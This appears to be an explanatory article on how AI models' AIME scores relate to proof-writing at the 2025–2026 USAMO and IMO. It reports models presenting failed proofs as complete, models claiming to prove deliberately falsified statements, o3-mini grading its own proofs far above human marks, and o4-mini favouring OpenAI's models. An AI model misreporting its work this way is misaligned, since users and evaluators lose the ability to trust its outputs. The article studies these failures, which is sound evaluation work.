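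The AIME 2025 scores below are MathArena's, except for Grok 3's, which is xAI's own single-attempt figure.

| Model | AIME 2025 | Points out of 15 | USAMO 2025, out of 42 | USAMO 2025, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 89.2% | 13.4 | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 13.1 | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3, high effort | 89.2% | 13.4 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 91.7% | 13.8 | 8.0 | 19% |
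| DeepSeek-R1, January version | 70.0% | 10.5 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 11.6 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53.3% | 8.0 | 1.8 | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.2% | 7.4 | 1.5 | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.8% | 9.9 | 1.2 | 3% |
| o1-pro | – | – | 1.2 | 3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.7% | 13.0 | 0.9 | 2% |

o3-mini, the first model to reach the top-1% line on the AIME, came last with 0.9 points out of 42. The seven lowest scores are too close together to rank, so models with anywhere from 7.4 to 13.0 AIME points did about equally badly. Judges gave full marks to only one of these seven models' 168 solutions, a Grok 3 attempt at Problem 1.

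The top four models earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. They may have had an advantage, because OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek its updated R1, after the problems were public. Petrov and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems were public. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team, gives a score of just below 5% for the best model released before the contest, which would exclude Gemini. The Gemini version that Petrov and colleagues tested has March 25 in its name and was one of the five late additions, so 5% is the safer figure for models that could not have seen the problems.

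The USAMO is very hard for students too, and Petrov and colleagues give no student scores, so the results don't show how far a 13-point model falls short of a 13-point student. But students usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, while the models almost always presented their solutions as complete. The notable exceptions were two o3 attempts at Problem 2, which stated that they had no rigorous solution.

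### What went wrong in the proofs

The judges recorded the first serious error in each solution, most often flawed logic. In Problem 2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proved a statement for one index and then treated it as proved for all of them. o3-mini often skipped a crucial step, calling it "trivial". Models also tended to repeat the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. In Problem 3, a two-player game, o3-mini and most of the other models argued that Bob wins, but Alice has a winning strategy. Arithmetic errors were rare, except in the January version of R1.

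Some of the errors look like habits from training on final answers. The models often checked a few small cases, saw a pattern and asserted it in general. Problem 5 shows why this works on the AIME but not on the USAMO. It asks for which positive integers k the expression

(1 ÷ (n + 1)) × (sum of the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle)

is a whole number for every positive integer n. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so the sum is 2 + 2ᵏ, and it must be divisible by 3. When k is odd, 2ᵏ leaves a remainder of 2, so the sum leaves a remainder of 1 and the expression is not a whole number. That rules out every odd k. Even values pass this test, and they keep passing in later rows. With k = 4, row 3 gives 164 ÷ 4 = 41 and row 4 gives 1,810 ÷ 5 = 362.

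Trying a few rows suggests, correctly, that every even k works. An AIME version of the problem might ask how many such k are below 100, and that guess would be enough to get the answer, 49, and earn the full point. The USAMO asks for a proof that even k work for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then assumed the answer was a single integer and boxed 2. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that bases rewards on a boxed answer.

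Models were also bad at recognising failed proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the marking scheme and a correct solution, and had them mark the solutions. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges gave them 0.9. o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

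Balunovic and colleagues repeated the experiment on the July 2025 IMO. This time each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Human judges graded the chosen solution. The whole process ran four times.

| Model | AIME 2025 | IMO 2025, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 13.3 |
| o3 | 89.2% | 7.0 |
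| o4-mini | 91.7% | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 89.2% | 2.9 |

GPT-5 scored 16 points, 3 short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. It nearly solved Problem 5, averaging 6.8 points out of 7, but scored nothing on Problems 2 and 6. OpenAI released the model some weeks after the contest, which may have given it a slight advantage.

These six models scored within 7.5 percentage points of each other on the AIME, but the best IMO score is more than five times the worst. The May version of R1 had the best USAMO score and the worst IMO score. DeepSeek released it after the USAMO and before the IMO, so its training data may have included the USAMO problems, although the difference could also be chance because each contest has only six problems.

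The IMO scores are generous compared with the AIME scores because the IMO solutions were selected, while the AIME scores come from single attempts. One judge who looked at some of the unselected solutions estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without selection. But a bronze medal is a harsh standard for judging what an AIME score implies. Each country sends at most six students to the IMO, while about 55 American students a year score in the top 1% on the AIME. Most students with 13 or 14 points would not win a medal either.

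### How the gap narrowed

Models' ability to write proofs may have come later than their ability to solve AIME problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in July 2025, OpenAI's experimental model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), although only Google's result had official certification.

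Ordinary models caught up by the following spring. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the March 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 98.2%. A jury of three models marked the solutions, and people then reviewed all of them. The review changed few marks, but a single model was a less reliable judge. Gemini, marking alone, would have given Claude Opus 4.6 66.1% instead of 47.0%.

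The 2026 IMO results are similarly strong:

- Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe an Nvidia system that scored 30 out of 42 from the official graders, one point above the cutoff for a gold medal. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.
- *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five models on the same problems. Claude Fable 5 solved the whole contest, while Problem 3 defeated the other four in all 18 of their runs with coding agents. Other models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.
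- *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports 6 out of 6 for a system built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same for one built on the open model Kimi K3. It used versions of the problems written in a formal language, with no partial credit.

Nvidia's system needed training on proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tuned one of its three models on about 415,000 examples, more than half of them attempts to check a proof rather than write one, and trained another by reinforcement learning on proof problems. The system used about 2.3 billion tokens on the six problems, or 385 million per problem, which is some 25,000 times GPT-5's average per problem on the final-answer contests of 2025. Its internal checkers put its total at about 32 points, two too many, and the whole excess was on Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders scored at one point each.

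The premise about related abilities was false for o3-mini and is much closer to true for GPT-5.5, but their AIME scores barely reflect the difference. o3-mini scored 86.7% on AIME 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026, while their scores on the USAMO, an Olympiad that requires written proofs, were 2% and 98%.

Models have improved less at recognizing when a proof has failed. The MathArena team took results from recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passes if it points out that the statement is false or says it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. Few students could tell whether these statements are true, but a good student asked to prove one would probably admit to being stuck. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect USAMO proofs but claimed to prove most of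 the false statements.

### Harder problems without proofs

Models' trouble with proofs in 2025 could have come from a lack of practice writing them. The 30 problems that MathArena uses from HMMT, the student tournament organised by Harvard and MIT, ask only for final answers, so they test whether AIME skill carries over to harder problems of the same type. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025, with the distance from the top-1% line in brackets. That line is 84.4% for AIME and 66.8% for HMMT.

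| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o1, medium effort | 81.7% (−2.7) | 48.3% (−18.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% (−0.2) | 67.5% (+0.7) |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.7% (+2.3) | 67.5% (+0.7) |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% (+6.4) | 92.5% (+25.7) |
| GLM 4.5 | 93.3% (+8.9) | 77.5% (+10.7) |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% (+10.6) | 88.3% (+21.5) |

o1 may have been level with the top 1% of students on the AIME, but on HMMT its confidence interval runs from 39.4% to 57.2%, far below the line. Judging by the AIME alone, o1 and o3-mini are 5 points apart and belong almost in the same group of students. On HMMT they are 19 points apart.

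The AIME's low ceiling probably also explains why Grok 4 scores below GLM 4.5 on the AIME but 15 points above it on HMMT. The two contests also draw different students, since AIME qualifiers come from everyone who does well on the AMC, while HMMT entrants choose to compete in a tournament at a university. A claim that a model is "in the top 1%" therefore needs to name the contest, because the percentage, the problems and the students all vary by contest.

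### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also get an AIME point without a sound solution. Blind guesses are rarely right, but guesses made after some real work are right much more often. A contestant can test small cases and extend the pattern, as with the even values of k above, or assume that a triangle has a convenient shape. A contestant can also try candidates one at a time, such as the number bases in Problem 1 of the 2025 AIME I.

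Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied how often this kind of thing happens. They call a solution a false positive if its final answer is right but its reasoning contains one of four errors:

- a jump that leaves out essential steps
- a logical error, such as an unjustified assumption
- a calculation error that another error cancels out
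- a misunderstanding of a theorem or of the problem

The test problems included all 90 from the 2022 to 2024 AIME exams. People read the solutions step by step because models, even GPT-4o, were poor at finding the flaws.

False positives, or flawed solutions with the right answer, appeared in every model, problem set and answering method tested. Making more attempts and selecting among them did not solve the problem, since a scorer can pick a flawed solution. The measure most vulnerable to false positives was counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This matters for the reinforcement learning studies that count problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

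The study's definition of a false positive is strict, because a solution that skips steps counts as one even if the model could have filled them in. Many students' AIME scratch work would fail the same test. The study also covers only versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math, which had no reasoning training like o1's, so it gives no false-positive rate for the models that reached the top-1% line.

Some false positives are harder to explain as missing detail. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions in which invalid steps suddenly lead to the correct answer. In one example, the model solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then gives the correct value, x = 73, on the next line. The written steps don't lead to 73, so the model may have remembered it or reached it in a way the text doesn't show.

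Consistency across runs limits how much luck could have contributed to the scores. GPT-5 missed only 6 of its 120 answers on AIME 2025, so it must have solved at least 24 of the 30 problems in all four runs. o3-mini missed 16, so it solved at least 14 problems every time. A model is unlikely to get the same problem right by chance four times, but it could repeat a faulty shortcut that happens to give the right answer, and only someone reading the solutions would notice.

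### Whether models and students find the same problems hard

If models solved AIME problems the way students do, the two groups should mostly fail on the same ones. MathArena publishes each model's result on each problem, but matching counts for students are harder to find. The OTIS Mock AIME, the practice exam that Epoch AI and METR use to test models, probably offers the best comparison. OTIS (2025) gives the number of correct answers to each problem, with 83 official entrants on the first paper. Comparing those counts with models' results would directly test whether models and students fail on the same problems.

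Other contests suggest that the match is loose:

- In *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025), models found problems at the fourth of six difficulty levels easier than problems at the third. The suggested reason is that people rate problems as hard if they need long calculations or a lot of recalled knowledge, and models are good at both.
- *M3Kang* (2026) compares models with students on the Kangaroo, an international multiple-choice contest for schoolchildren. Model accuracy did not fall steadily as the problems got harder for people. On problems with pictures, most models did better at the higher levels, where the task depends less on seeing and more on abstract reasoning.
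- *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (2024) found only a weak correlation between children's accuracy and models' accuracy on each problem. Models did slightly better on the problems that took children longer.

Two of these three involve pictures, which the AIME mostly doesn't need, and the 2024 study used models that are now old. Still, they show that a high score on hard problems doesn't guarantee the easier skills a student would learn first. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78.3% on MathArena's final-answer contests for strong high school students, but 72.3% on the 2025 Kangaroo for middle schoolers, which people find much easier.

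### The case for the score

The AIME is more useful for judging which of two models is stronger. Balunovic and colleagues calculated rank correlations between contests, which measure how similarly two contests order the same models. A value of 100% means an identical order, and 0% means no relationship. The correlations among AIME, HMMT and CMIMC (the Carnegie Mellon tournament) were all above 80%. The team concluded that results from one contest generalise well to similar ones.

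This is good evidence that the AIME measures more than the ability to solve its own 30 problems. Part of the agreement comes from the models' wide range of ability, though, because GPT-4o would score below GPT-5 on any reasonable test. Among the twelve models in MathArena's main table, all of which scored at least 83% on the AIME, the rank correlation between AIME and HMMT is only about 60%.

Across the ten models above that have 2025 scores on both the AIME and the USAMO, which requires proofs, the rank correlation between the two is about 70%. Nearly all of that comes from the gap between the four newest models and the rest, and among the other six the correlation is about zero. The agreement was closer in 2026, when the correlation between average score on final-answer contests and USAMO score was about 86% for seven models in *Beyond Benchmarks*. That average includes problems much harder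 than the AIME's, chosen because earlier models had failed them, so it can still distinguish between models that the AIME no longer can. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fourth of the seven on final answers but sixth on proofs.
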